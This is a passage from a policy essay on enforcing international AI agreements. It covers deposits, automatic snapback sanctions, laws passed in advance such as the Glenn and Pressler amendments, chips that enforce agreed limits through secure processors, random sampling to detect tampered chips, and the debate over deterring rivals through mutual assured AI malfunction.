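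The government of the country holding a deposit could also freeze it. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. After that, China would probably not leave a large deposit where the United States could freeze it, and the United States would not leave one where China could. They could split the money among several neutral countries, but a state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to threaten all of them. Deposits therefore suit violations that bring limited gains, such as hiding a modest stock of chips.

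### Sanctions that start unless members stop them

Snapback reverses the usual rule that members must agree before they punish. Similarly, since 1995 the WTO has adopted rulings and authorised retaliation unless every member objects, including the one that won the case. A losing government can no longer block a decision by itself, as it could under the earlier trade agreement.

An AI agreement could make sanctions take effect by default by granting benefits that expire unless they are renewed. Suppose that the United States licensed chip sales to China for three months at a time, and each licence lapsed unless inspectors certified that China was complying. A government that wanted to forgive a violation would then have to act openly to let the sales continue.

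The automatic step still needs a reliable trigger. If one country can activate it alone, that country may do so in bad faith or for reasons unrelated to the violation. In August 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback against Iran two years after leaving the deal, and most Security Council members held that it no longer had the right to do so. If several countries have to agree, any of them can hesitate, as the Europeans did. A finding by inspectors could be the trigger instead, but governments would then pressure the inspectors. Since a first alarm is often false, the automatic response should also be small and reversible by members.

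### Laws passed before the violation

A parliament can make a sanction take effect sooner by passing it into law before anyone breaks the agreement. The US Congress did this for nuclear tests in 1994. The Glenn Amendment required the president to cut off aid, credit and certain exports to any country that tested a nuclear device and was not a recognised nuclear weapons state. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later.

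The 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan took effect quickly but did not last. In July, Congress exempted food exports, partly because American farmers wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons at the end of May. In October, Congress let the president waive most of the other measures. President Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had given up its nuclear weapons. A law requiring sanctions removes the delay in imposing them, but the government may still be tempted to forgive the violation, and the legislature can change the law.

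A government can also avoid making the finding that would trigger the law. From 1985, the Pressler Amendment allowed most American aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme, while Pakistan was helping the United States against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. An AI law would be harder to evade if inspectors made the finding and the government had to publish its reasons for rejecting it.

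### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

If AI chips could block a forbidden run, no government would have to decide whether to punish it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a design in which each chip carries a separate secure processor that could prove to others what the chip had done, or block operations that break an agreed rule. A tamper-resistant enclosure would disable the device if somebody tried to open it. For rules whose violation the processor can detect, the implementation delay would fall almost to zero.

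#### Agreeing on a design

Both sides would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie point out that many people suspect the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and that a weakness in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find. The two blocs could design the system together and justify each choice to each other. If they could not work together that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from around 5% to around 10% of the chip's cost.

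Rival countries would also have to decide who could change the rules or switch off chips. If either country could do so alone, it could disable the other's data centres in a crisis. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement through hardware, but if both countries had to agree, a violator could veto action against itself. The safest rules are therefore those that both countries fix in advance and the chips apply without further permission, although such rules would be hard to adapt if a new training method made them obsolete.

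#### Catching tampered and hidden chips

Production needs supervision too, because a factory could make some chips with a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If a batch contains n compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices but less than 10% for 100. Someone trying to copy a powerful model out of the protected system might need only one compromised device, and the chance that the sample includes it is 0.1%. Sampling is therefore better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing model theft.

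Chips without the secure processor leave a larger gap, because members would still have to find any hidden stockpiles of them. Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation will deter attacks that members can detect, so the hardware does not remove the need for credible sanctions. Once chips with the processor are hard enough to tamper with, they could reduce how often members need sanctions by preventing violations that companies and officials might commit with ordinary chips.

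### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence that does not depend on an agreement. If one state tried to gain control through a much more powerful AI system, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends that states agree on how such a conflict may escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow more transparency.

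Sabotage has two advantages over the sanctions discussed so far. Like the slowdowns in the race models, it can remove a lead. Threatening sabotage may also be more credible than threatening to race, because the country that carries it out gains from delaying its rival. Whether that gain is large enough to make the threat credible depends on the risk of war.

Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how likely sabotage must be to avoid war before it is better than waiting. A country that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, and one that keeps the pause intact gets 2.5. Suppose that sabotage either restores the pause or starts a war worth 0. If the country is certain that its rival is breaking out, sabotage is better than waiting when it has more than a 24% chance of avoiding war. But if only 9% of breakout alarms are true, as in the earlier example, ignoring an alarm is worth about 2.33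 on average, so sabotage would need more than a 93% chance of avoiding war.

Critics have focused on this uncertainty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals could miss rapid progress or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. An attack on a harmless project could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney doubt in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that states could see enough of each other's progress or reliably stop it. David Abecassis of MIRI wants a clearer and earlier red line, because a threat that applies only once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves could come too late.

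The threat of sabotage might also encourage the secrecy that makes it dangerous. A government that expected attacks on its largest data centres could spread its chips over many hardened sites, which would leave rivals less time to respond and make inspections harder. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency to prevent this, but a country that reveals where its projects are also shows its rival what to attack. An agreement with inspections could reduce false alarms before anyone considered sabotage. Without one, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence, with no neutral body to check whether the suspected project existed.
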